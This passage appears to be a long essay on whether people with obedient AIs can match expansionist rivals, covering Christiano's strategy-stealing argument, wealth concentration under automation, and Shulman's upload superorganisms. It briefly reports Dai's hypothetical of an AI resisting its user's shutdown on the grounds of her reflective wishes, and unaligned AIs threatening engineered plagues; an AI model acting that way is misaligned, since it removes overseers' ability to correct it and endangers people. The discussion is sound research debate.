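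Matching a rival's strategy seems feasible if Ruth and Karl run the same AI, but less so if Karl owns the company that trains the best one and rents Ruth last year's version. The blog essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the situation to a hedge fund that accidentally gives a tenth of its money to a competitor and splits the rest into nine funds of the same size. The nine can fail to keep up because the competitor hides its methods or because its method needs machine-learning engineers they do not have, and giving everyone an obedient AI does not remove either problem.

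### Why the influence has to be flexible

Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Christiano specifies flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

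Without flexibility, copying a rival's strategy would often be useless. An AI that wants paperclips can influence the future by making them, but humans who did the same would only have more paperclips. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that such a strategy is also less of a threat, because making paperclips uses up power without adding to it. The dangerous strategies bring in money, land or energy, which are useful for nearly anything. People can copy these strategies and, in Christiano's example, the money simply goes into a different bank account.

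He also expects influence to matter more over time. Groups with different preferences should eventually find the bargains that leave nobody worse off than necessary, although he notes that bargaining can fail. They would still have to settle how much weight each group's preferences get. He thinks that present decisions, apart from their effect on the risk of extinction, hardly change the total available, because they can speed up or delay the settlement of space by only decades, while the stars change over billions of years. On that view, someone who cares only about the distant future loses very little by gathering resources now and deciding what to do with them in a century.

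Christiano says he has no clean argument for the assumption but considers it a good enough approximation to act on. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote many probing comments on the post, suggested that the assumption was really a goal, something to bring about. Christiano agreed that the goal deserved its own name.

### Ruth copies Karl

Suppose Ruth reinvests 90 per cent of her earnings, as Karl does. After fifty years they each have about 7,400 units, and she can spend her half on the town. Her AI's obedience helps because she can trust it to grow her money and return it when she asks.

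Unlike hers, Christiano's setting has a majority whose members are not fighting among themselves. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, commented in his summary of Christiano's post that if people had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and were not fighting among themselves, they would probably keep at least 99 per cent. He was less sure how the world would get into that position. Assuming that every AI is obedient gets the world most of the way there, but the remaining problem is fighting among people. Owners who care about human lives may not form a majority, and each of them has to decide separately to copy Karl.

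Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not be able to build aligned AIs, but this problem does not arise if AIs are obedient. He is less worried about institutions coming to serve their own agendas, because most of a company's influence passes to people as wages and dividends. Other items concern threats in bargaining, simple goals that are easier to rally people around, and AIs that reason from different starting beliefs. Several of the rest apply just as much when AIs all obey their human owners.

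### How owners who care about people could still fall behind

A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, because later generations would have wishes of their own. Christiano calls this the most obvious way in which strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he is about ten times less worried by it than by other kinds of value drift. We have our own values because earlier generations let theirs be replaced, and he is inclined to do the same for the next generation. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within sixty years, which would make the handover between generations optional. He is more concerned about stranger changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

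Drift could affect Ruth more than Karl, because his standing instruction to keep reinvesting needs no interpretation. Once the town has changed, someone has to judge what Ruth's "Look after the town" means, and her successors may judge differently from her. Some owners might also not care what their successors want. Carlsmith (2025) notes in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* that such owners would save whatever others spend on preventing drift.

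Human bodies are another weakness. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people live on. Christiano adds that machines might be more vulnerable than people, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. At the extreme, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed, although he thinks this will almost certainly never be necessary. Karl has a body too, but he could protect himself with a bunker and a few years of food. Ruth wants to protect a whole town, which would need clean air, hospitals and farms, and the more people she cares about, the more she has to spend on defence.

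A rival could also redirect Ruth's fortune by changing her mind, without tampering with her AI, if the AI does whatever she wants. She could refuse to talk to strangers, but most people want to keep talking to each other despite the risk. Some values may also be easier to argue for than others. Persuasive AIs would then shift influence towards those values, and people with other values could not simply use the same arguments. This would not obviously favour expansion, since Karl can promise his investors a high return but Ruth can show people a clinic that treats their children.

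Taylor's game always has exactly one unit to divide, so players can't destroy anything, whereas real owners can. Suppose a hundred owners each hold 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and each can take a shortcut that increases their own holding by a fifth but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. An owner who takes it alone raises their expected share to nearly 1.2 per cent, even after allowing for the risk. All the others can copy this strategy, but if they do, everyone's share returns to 1 per cent and there is about a 63 per cent chance that everybody dies.

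Christiano doubted that recklessness was a big problem, because he thought it much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end all suffering, and could build AIs with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Assuming that AIs are obedient doesn't rule this out, because an AI that faithfully serves such a person is as intent-aligned as any other.

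Threats work in a similar way. Karl might threaten to wreck the electricity grid unless he gets at least 70 per cent of it. Ruth can make the same threat, but he will not believe her, because her town needs the grid. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher who commented on the post, lists threats to destroy value among the failures that arise because the real world is not a fixed sum. He adds that small groups have less reason to spend resources on things like avoiding extinction, yet benefit just as much when larger groups do.

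Ruth may also object to how Karl makes his money. The most competitive strategy might involve lying, exploitation, tyranny or a great deal of suffering. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort in the success of liberal societies, since the evidence covers about a century and only a few of the possible political arrangements. Dai gave a more extreme example, where the best way to gain resources is to run large numbers of software processes that suffer. He suggested that a rival might choose such a method so that people with scruples could not copy it. Christiano answered that he was not sure this was possible.

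Dai's example applies directly to digital workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker that feels nothing costs $1 an hour to run and one that suffers costs 90 cents. If competition has pushed the hourly rent for a worker down to 90 cents, Ruth would lose money running workers that feel nothing. She would lose little by owning neither type, just as she lost little by switching off her 25 copies, unless the suffering workers kept earning more for years than anything else she was willing to buy.

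An audience member asked Carlsmith whether failures like these favour bad values or could just as easily favour good ones. He conceded that his argument was a little unfair, because he could choose any rival from all possible value systems. He said a real rival might have scruples or fragile dependants too, which he saw as a reason for hope. He still thought the assumption might well be false in important ways, and he worried most about agents that want growth for its own sake.

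### Caring about the present

Most people spend much of what they have on the present, while an owner who cares only about the distant future does not. In Christiano's illustration, such an owner turns 1 per cent of resources into about 10 per cent of long-run influence. This would happen if everyone else put about an eleventh of their 99 per cent towards the long run, since they would then be investing 9 per cent of all resources against the rival's 1 per cent.

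He regards this as a one-time advantage. To a first approximation, he says, one can consider only people's preferences about the long term. The rival has a larger share of those than of total resources, but from then on everyone competes for the future on equal terms, so a rival with 10 per cent keeps 10 per cent. He also thinks the majority might recover some of what it lost, for example by taxing savers.

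Dai called this "too glib". He argued that if people would wish, after careful thought, they had cared more about the long term, even a single loss could deprive them of much of what the universe might have offered. He also doubted that the advantage would come only once. Christiano replied that he does worry about people who neglect or misunderstand the distant future, and about AI giving them new ways to damage it.

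Whether it comes only once seems to depend on how people save. Suppose the majority puts an eleventh of its wealth into a fund that reinvests everything, as the rival does, and never withdraws any of it. The rival then keeps his 10 per cent and gains no more. But Ruth has no such fund and spends 70 per cent of her earnings every year, so her share keeps falling. Dai raised a related worry, that human values may not be consistent over time. Someone might set up the fund in January and want the money back in June, and an obedient AI would presumably give it to her.

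Some people may have no separate long-term part to protect. A reader of Carlsmith's talk suggested that people who disagree about strategy-stealing may mean different things by "values". Some mean a goal, which can wait while its holder gathers resources. Others mean the way an animal or a traditional culture keeps itself going. A family that gives up its farm and festivals for fifty years to outgrow the neighbours can buy back the land, but it may no longer know how to live on it. Ruth's clinic is partly like this. If she copied Karl, its budget in the first year would fall to a seventh of what she now spends, and people who are ill that year would get nothing from her later wealth.

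### Can an AI that defers to its user compete?

Dai's most general objection was that an AI cannot both respect its user's short-term wishes and plan for the long term as well as an AI with no such constraint. People make mistakes, including failing to follow complicated strategies, and an AI that defers to its user will respect those mistakes. He gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might see that it was getting the better positions, but his only remedy would be to hand over every move to an AI of his own that simply played to win.

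Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". The user does not have to know which resources will be valuable. If she expects her rivals' resources to be more useful than the ones her AI is gathering, her AI would do better, by her own standards, to gather what they are gathering.

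Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, which described AIs that fix a particular bug or book an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano seemed to him to define short-term preferences narrowly when arguing that his approach was safe and broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were meant only as a step in training. The AI that people used would learn from an even smarter AI that knew everything an unaligned one would know about which resources were worth having. He took the user's preferences to be what she would want on reflection.

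That answer raises another difficulty, because what Ruth would want on reflection can differ from what she says now. Dai gave the example of an AI that resists being switched off by its user because it believes she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano acknowledged that it might be wise to build AIs that always accept correction, even where people would on reflection prefer otherwise. The exchange ended without agreement when Christiano said he would not have time to continue.

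Dai's objection has less force between two human owners than between a human and an unaligned AI. Karl's AI has to defer to him just as Ruth's has to defer to her, so both owners are at the same disadvantage against an AI that plans for itself. But the owner who delegates more will probably plan better, and Karl can delegate nearly everything because he can judge the result by one number. Ruth would want to check what her AI had done to the town along the way, which takes time.

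Her other choice is to give her AI a vague order to do whatever it takes to keep up with Karl. If the AI then closes the clinic, it may be right about what she would want on reflection, and she may still be horrified. To match Karl, she has to trust her AI with decisions she would once have made herself.

### More copies whoever wins

Suppose that none of these problems arises and Ruth matches Karl exactly. If each unit of wealth pays for one digital worker, together they have nearly 14,900 workers after fifty years. If she had kept spending as she did at first, they would have had about 7,900. By defending her half of the wealth, she nearly doubles the number of digital workers.

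She would not avoid this by investing in land and power stations instead. They would earn as much as Karl's fleet only because other people wanted to use them to run copies, so her money would still indirectly help build the same economy.

She also has to keep matching Karl. If she turns to spending in year fifty-one and he does not, her share starts to fall again. She benefits from waiting only if the race ends, either because nothing is left to expand into or because the owners agree to stop. Christiano's argument can allow for this more easily, since it concerns the very long run and he expects the resources of space to be finite, but a person with a town to look after cannot wait until all of them are claimed.

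If the copies are digital minds, her influence may also be less flexible than she expected. She meant to turn her 7,400 units into hospitals and schools, but those units are now 7,400 minds, and to spend them she would have to switch them off or sell them to Karl. If she has scruples about that, much of her wealth is already committed to keeping them running. The minds have also been living, well or badly, during the fifty years she regarded as preparation.

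An owner who mainly wants to keep the world from filling up with digital minds is in the worst position, because adopting Karl's strategy immediately defeats her purpose. She could imitate him until she had enough influence to pass a law against the practice, but by then Karl would have just as much influence to oppose it, and many other people would be making a living from the copies.

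## The saver and the spender: who ends up owning the AI economy

Someone with a job can spend everything her savings earn and still have an income next year. Her wage may even rise because other people's savings pay for equipment, which usually makes workers more productive. If AIs did all the work, she would have to live on what she owned, and spending more now would leave her with less income later.

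The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel trace the effects of this change in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because an extra machine is worth little without people to work it. Owners who kept adding machines therefore lowered their own returns and raised wages. In rich countries, the owners of capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour) have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income.

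Capital and labour are *gross complements* if adding capital shrinks capital owners' share of income, and *gross substitutes* if it raises that share. Trammell and Patel expect capable enough AI to make capital and labour substitutes, because robots can build, run and repair more robots. Nearly all income would then go to whoever owns the machines.

### How quickly the savers catch up

The *reinvestment rate* is the share of an owner's returns that goes back into growth. If wealth W earns a return r and its owner reinvests a fraction s of that return, the wealth grows at the rate s × r and becomes W × e^(srt) after t years.

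Suppose expansionists like Karl own 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest 90 per cent of what it earns, while everyone else owns 99 per cent and reinvests 50 per cent. At a return of 20 per cent a year, the expansionists' wealth grows at 18 per cent and everyone else's at 10 per cent. The expansionists own half of all wealth when e^(0.08t) = 99, which takes about 57 years. After another 57 years they own 99 per cent. At a return of 100 per cent, the growth rates differ by 40 percentage points and the expansionists reach half in about 11.5 years.

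Christiano thought a rival could gain only once from the majority's spending on the present, but here the majority keeps no fund untouched, so the rival gains every year.

But by the time the expansionists catch up, the spenders are about 310 times richer than they were at the start. This holds at either return, since a higher return speeds up both sides' growth in the same proportion. The spenders also live better at that point, because the two groups have equal wealth but the spenders spend half their income and the expansionists spend a tenth.

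The figure of eleven and a half years depends on people spending half their income however large it gets. At a return of 100 per cent, they would be spending half of everything they own each year. They might instead keep spending 10 per cent of their wealth a year, as they did when the return was 20 per cent, while the expansionists spend 2 per cent. The growth rates would then differ by 8 points at any return, and the expansionists would take 57 years to catch up even in the faster economy. The simplest textbook model of a person who plans ahead predicts this second pattern. Faster growth therefore helps the expansionists catch up sooner only if other people's spending rises in step with their income.

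### Why the most patient household could own everything

The worked example assumes how much each side reinvests. Economists usually derive this from patience, measured by the return a household needs before it will put off spending. Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, showed that the most patient household does end up with all the wealth in a standard growth model. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that this happens after some finite time in Ramsey's original version.

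Suppose Karl's family will save whenever capital returns more than 2 per cent a year and Ruth's will save only above 4 per cent. When the return is 10 per cent, both families save. As capital accumulates, the return falls, and at 4 per cent Ruth's family stops adding to its wealth. Karl's family still gains by saving, so the return keeps falling. Below 4 per cent, Ruth's family would rather spend its capital than hold it. The process ends with a return of 2 per cent and Karl's family owning everything.

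In Ramsey's economy this is less grim than it sounds, because the impatient families cannot borrow against future wages and so never fall into debt. They also keep earning wages, which Karl's capital has raised, but they would lose those wages under full automation.

The result also depends on the return falling. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the return stays constant, households split into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. At a steady 20 per cent, Ruth's family would be in the second group, along with Karl's. It would get richer for ever, though its share would still shrink because Karl's family saves more. A moderately impatient family would do worst in an economy where AIs do all the work and returns fall anyway, perhaps because land or energy is running out. It would then sell its capital and have no wages to live on.

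Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked more generally which households keep any wealth in the long run. In economies where people can trade against every risk, this depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. If every owner had an equally good AI adviser, their beliefs might converge, and then only differences in patience would determine who kept wealth. A taste for expansion plays no part in the result. Someone who wanted to fund clinics in the year 3000, and was as patient as Karl, would hold on to wealth as well as he did.

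Real markets do not let people insure against everything. Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete in this way, the conclusion can fail, and other features of people's preferences can affect who survives. They later showed that the conditions they and others had found necessary for survival were not sufficient.

Ramsey's households also live for ever and never change their minds. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let new people keep entering the economy with no wealth. In some of their cases the most patient still own everything, but in others less patient people hold capital too. A likely reason is that newcomers dilute the patient families' capital, which keeps the return high enough for others to save. But newcomers have to save out of wages, so in a fully automated economy most of them could not start saving.

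### Who would inherit the earth

Trammell and Patel apply this reasoning to present-day wealth using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. They put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and all capital were equally productive, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and cheap houses are not useful for building robots. Ownership of the shares that would gain most from automation is even more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of over 0.9.

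Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates, and even a small group of persistent savers would keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

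Large fortunes may also earn higher returns. Private companies, which small investors mostly cannot buy into, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. If Ruth reinvests 90 per cent of her income, as Karl does, but earns 18 per cent on her money while he earns 20, her wealth relative to his will halve about every 38 years. In the earlier example, she could keep up by investing in land and power stations, but that depended on their paying the same return.

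Trammell and Patel think attitudes to risk will matter as well. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple the money put into it or lose it all. Investing everything ten times in a row gives the highest average result, but leaves only about a one in a thousand chance of having any money left. Someone who invests a quarter of her wealth each time typically gains about 6 per cent a round. She is following the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. Attitudes to risk play no such role in Blume and Easley's result, because their households can adjust how much they save.

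So the wealth would end up with those who start out rich, save heavily, take the right amount of risk and can bind their heirs to do the same. It would not go to families with many children unless a government capped inequality. This resembles Hanson's prediction that the lineages of uploads that copied themselves most eagerly would lose out to those that invested carefully.

Heirs used to break up family fortunes by squandering them. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy a family that did this could essentially never recover, because its children could not work their way back up. They expect rich families to respond by using trusts to limit what heirs can spend. Poor countries would face the same problem. They have grown quickly by importing equipment that made their workers more productive, and if they could no longer do so, their incomes would stay roughly in proportion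 to the capital they had when the economy was automated.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds several of the premises absurd. They assume, mostly without saying so, that humans will keep owning the capital and that everyone will respect property claims of any size, even to whole galaxies. If AIs could own property, he says, the AIs instructed to earn the highest return would end up with all of it.

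Obedient AIs would hold property for their owners. But if Karl ordered his AI to reinvest everything forever and then died, no living person would get anything from the money. Obedience also wouldn't stop Karl, while alive, from sending his AIs to seize Ruth's power stations. After reading Trammell and Patel's essay, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a further problem for passive investors. Fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and people who bought a bit of everything beforehand may own none of them. The researcher expected AIs to profit from knowing more about these new assets. If all AIs were obedient, that profit would go to the owners of the best-informed ones.

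### Can machines replace people entirely?

Everything so far assumes that income from work falls to almost nothing. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks that machines may well take a growing share of income, but that their taking all of it is a "knife-edge" case. For labour's share to reach zero, either machines must replace people perfectly, so that nobody has an advantage at anything, or capital must grow without limit while wages lag behind.

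The second route requires the next machine to be worth buying no matter how many there already are. Albrecht estimates that investors want perhaps 3 per cent a year for delaying their spending, and that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year as better models appear. Each new machine would then have to return more than 33 per cent a year, for ever. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, by which point capital might be receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

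Obsolescence slows accumulation less than this suggests, because machines lose value when better or cheaper ones appear, and the next year's savings then buy more or better machines. In Hanson's growth model, computer prices fall by about 29 per cent a year, yet the economy grows by 45 per cent. Albrecht's "for ever" is harder to answer, since no economy has unlimited land.

It matters to the spenders whether capital takes 80 per cent of income or all of it. If a fifth of income still went to wages, everybody else would have that fifth to live on even if the most patient household owned every machine on earth, though perhaps a few star performers would collect most of it.

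Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect that wages would survive. He argues in *What will be scarce?* that as people get richer, they spend more on things whose value depends on a human having provided them, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and handmade goods. Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print the only copy raised its value by 44 per cent if a human had made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI had.

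Trammell took up the question himself in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and began with the best case for human workers. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human service, and let her satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Labour's share of her spending rises as machine-made goods multiply, even though she can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machines and at most one from people. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which falls very fast for machine-made goods, while the supply of human labour is limited. With L fixed at 1, labour gets about 12 per cent of her spending when K is 2, about 52 per cent when K is 5 and about 99 per cent when K is 10.

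Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that Mongolians would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their income on singers. Since then people have invented cars and smartphones, and the share of income spent on songs is still close to zero. Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and now has under a fifth, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Human company also takes time, so once machine-made entertainment is good enough, people might prefer it to a human concert even if the tickets are free.

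Imas replied that he was asking a narrower question, about where spending and jobs go once machines make most goods cheaply. He accepts that labour's share may fall but expects it to remain substantial. Trammell answered in the comments that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. Nursing and teaching are better evidence for Imas than concerts, since they already employ millions of people. But machines have never been able to do those jobs, so neither side can test what people will choose when a machine does them equally well.

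The economist Garett Jones considered the opposite case, in which capital's share of income falls to zero. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reproduces two of his thought experiments. In one, machines are useless without people. In the other, AI makes capital so abundant that it is free, like air. The second resembles the market for copies in which rents fell to running costs and the surplus went to the owners of things that nobody could copy. If machines became free, the income would still have to go to somebody, starting with the owners of land and energy.

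### What a smaller share can buy

Mowshowitz sees nothing inherently wrong with one person owning a comfortable flat and another owning a galaxy. If people lived well and did not age, he would gladly accept this. A passage in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the best version of such a future as a "much richer Norway", unequal and very static, where everyone has a great standard of living. The spenders in the worked example would be well on the way to that standard of living, with 310 times their original wealth after 57 years, as long as the supply of things they wanted to buy grew as fast as the economy.

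Some things, such as farmland, cannot grow like that. Suppose rent on farmland always takes the same share of total income. Over those 57 years, total income and rents both grow about 620-fold, while the spenders' income grows only 310-fold, so they can rent about half as much land as before. Food prices would rise along with rents unless farmers learned to grow food on much less land.

Owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel, and that share has shown few signs of rising. They presume it would approach 100 per cent once technology had nearly reached its limits and solar panels and robot factories covered the planet. If land's share rose from 5 to 50 per cent, a family that had spent a twentieth of its budget on land, directly or through food, would have to spend half to get a smaller amount. Growth would also be slowing by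 then, because the machines would need the same land and energy that the family needs. Returns would fall, and the less patient owners would start to sell, as in Ramsey's economy.

If Ruth's town owned its farms and a power plant, it could still feed itself however rich Karl became and however high rents went, provided that the law protected its ownership and nobody sold. Trammell and Patel mention that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so ordinary savers can still afford land of that kind. But if the town spent all its income on clinics and had to buy food from Karl, its smaller share would hurt it directly.

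People who own nothing would depend on wages. The economist Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo concluded two centuries ago that machinery could lower wages while raising total output. Trammell thinks wages may well rise in absolute terms, since people and robots would be better at different things and could trade, but that they could also fall to zero. In Hanson's model, nothing keeps the wage above the price of a human's food. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort in such a rich world. The tax would depend on the consent of people who no longer needed anybody's work.

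A smaller share can also hurt when nothing is scarce. Trammell's Forethought essay discusses "contest goods", such as weapons, cybersecurity, advertising and lawyers, whose value depends on having more of them than the other side. If lawyers stop making much difference once both sides have good ones, the person with the smaller fortune is safe in court. In a war between small armies, luck might sometimes save the weaker side, but with enough forces on each side, victory could go almost automatically to whoever spent more. Ruth could then keep or use only as much of her wealth as Karl allowed, even if it had grown 310-fold.

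### What the savers are saving for

Patience is only a willingness to wait, so even the most patient household in Ramsey's economy eventually stops adding capital. Once returns have stopped falling, it has no reason to save more, and it spends everything its capital earns beyond upkeep. What it buys depends on what it likes.

Even the expansionists in the worked example spend a tenth of their income. By year 57 that tenth is about thirty times the income of the entire economy at the start. If they chose to, the expansionists could use a fraction of it to support everyone alive at the start in great comfort.

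High returns can also let a charity give money away and still grow quickly. In the United States, charitable foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year. A foundation that earned 20 per cent would reinvest three quarters of its income and fall behind Karl. If it earned 100 per cent, it would reinvest 95 per cent and outgrow him, while still paying for clinics. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly. So the selection that favours Karl over Ruth would also favour a patient charity over Ruth, and might even favour it over Karl.

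Some patient savers might spend their money on digital minds because they care about minds. In the Forethought essay, Trammell imagines a utilitarian who can turn one unit of capital into one happy artificial mind and values each mind as much as some small, fixed amount of her own satisfaction. Say that amount is 0.1 in the formula above. She would buy about 4.6 units of machine-made goods for herself, after which another unit would add less than 0.1 to her satisfaction, and spend the rest of her capital on minds. With 100 units, she would create about 95 of them. Labour would get less than 4 per cent of the total, whereas it got nearly everything under the same formula without the minds. Because she values each additional mind as much as the last, Trammell notes that one person with such preferences could drive capital's share towards 100 per cent if she accumulated enough.

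People could keep accumulating wealth without any benevolent motive. Trammell observes that rich people already compete for status by owning impressive companies, and the purest form of this competition is over who has the most wealth. Two such rivals would be enough to keep machines multiplying just so each could outdo the other, and neither would care whether the machines had welfare of their own.

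An owner who never spends anything grows his wealth fastest, but his advantage over Karl is small. At a return of 20 per cent, his wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and Karl's by 18. If he began with a thousandth of Karl's wealth, he would need about 345 years to catch up, and by then Karl's fortune would have grown by a factor of roughly a billion billion billion. Physical resources would almost certainly run out first. Higher returns would not help him, because he would catch up sooner but only after Karl's fortune had grown by the same factor. He could overtake Karl only if he started out nearly as rich. If they started with equal wealth, he would be twice as rich as Karl within 35 years.

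## Large teams of identical copies, and copies that can vote

In the examples so far, a copy has earned the same no matter who owned it. Karl pulls ahead of Ruth because he reinvests more, and having a larger fleet doesn't make each of his copies more productive. But a thousand copies might produce more under one owner than under ten. Copies could also bring in more than their wages if governments gave each of them a vote or a basic income.

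### Why companies stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not produce everything. *Diseconomies of Scale* points out that if size had no drawbacks, industries would keep concentrating until only one global firm remained. A large firm can spread the cost of designing a product over more sales, but size also has drawbacks, many of which come from supervision. Employees have their own aims, so an owner has to pay people to check their work and pay others to check those supervisors.

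*The Headless Firm* (2026) describes a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson in which each layer of managers passes on only part of what the layer above wants, and the losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each manager supervises ten people and passes on 90 per cent of the owner's intentions. A firm with 10,000 workers needs four layers of managers, so about 66 per cent gets through. A firm with 10 million workers needs seven, so about 48 per cent gets through. If managers passed on 99 per cent, about 96 and 93 per cent would get through, and the larger firm would need only a small saving from its size to outperform the smaller one.

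Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that obedient AIs would have roughly this effect. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) If all of a company's workers are AIs aligned to its chief executive, the company avoids almost every cost of people wanting different things, including monitoring and office politics. Employees often hide what they know from each other, but copies with the same aims can ask each other and get honest answers.

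Dai also expected such companies to merge, because monopolies in different industries waste less when they have one owner. Suppose one company makes all the world's batteries, at $20 each, and another makes the only torch, which needs one battery and costs nothing else to make. If torches were free, 100,000 people would take one, and each dollar added to the price loses 1,000 of them. The battery maker does best by charging $60. The torch maker then charges $80 and sells 20,000 torches, and together the companies earn $1.2 million. A single owner would count the battery at its real cost of $20, charge $60 for the torch, sell 40,000 and earn $1.6 million. Human companies may pass up a gain like this because the combined firm would be too hard to run. Dai concluded that, purely for efficiency, copies of one AGI might as well run the whole economy.

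Large organizations can be hard to run even when everyone in them is obedient. Rohin Shah, commenting on Dai's post, said that the trouble in the large companies he had worked for was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, rather than that his aims differed from theirs. Explaining such a plan to a loyal workforce could still take a lot of work. Copies of one model may be able to share a plan more easily than people can. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) observes that they have the same internal representations and can hand each other whole codebases and half-finished calculations. In its model, more competent workers raise output at every size but leave the most productive size unchanged, while better coordination makes that size larger. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives another reason to expect concentration: AI agents keep improving with more data,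 and a firm can duplicate each improvement across all its agents.

If these gains are large, Ruth could reinvest as much as Karl and still fall behind because her company is smaller. Competition would then favor companies that were already big, and copying quickly would help mainly as a way of getting big first.

### Workers who accept deletion

Carl Shulman, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument about uploads nine years before Dai. His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a *superorganism* as a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group gains mostly from deleting workers freely.

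People work much better at some times than at others. A superorganism could save an uploaded worker's state when she was at her best, start a fresh copy from it whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. But uploads who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

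He expected even more from training, because improvements in training build on each other. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies of one worker by different methods, use the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also test changes to the emulation software this way, although most changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

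Tests could show whether a worker is loyal as well as skilled. A superorganism could put copies of one saved worker through staged situations until it knew how she would behave, then staff an entire organisation with copies of her. Replacing each copy after a short time would stop the copies' aims from drifting apart.

Shulman had to explain why an upload would agree to any of this. Some people believe that survival consists in psychological continuity. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. An obedient AI needs no such beliefs, because it stops when its principal wants it to. Shulman's talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial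 intelligence*, extended the argument from uploads to intelligent software in general.

Once competition had pushed wages down to running costs, a small productivity advantage would be enough for superorganisms to displace ordinary uploads. Suppose an hour of hardware costs $1 and an ordinary upload earns $1 an hour. A superorganism whose copies produce 10 per cent more can offer $1.05 for the hardware and still make money. The ordinary upload can't pay that much. Shulman therefore expected superorganisms to make up most of the uploads in an unregulated market.

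Even so, there might be fewer copies at any one time than in a market with many owners. Shulman pointed out that a superorganism with a valuable skill would lose most of its profit if it copied itself until wages fell to their floor, and that its members could jointly limit copying without patents or courts. In the earlier market with room for 2,500 copies, the owners would have earned the most in total by stopping at 625, but each had a reason to make more. A lineage with shared aims avoids this problem, as does one person who owns all the copies with a particular skill. Mergers like the one between the torch and battery makers tend to increase the number of copies, because they raise output. If copies are minds, Shulman's method of working also increases the number of minds who ever live, even when the number running stays the same. A machine that starts a new copy every hour runs 8,760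 of them in a year.

### How far loyalty goes

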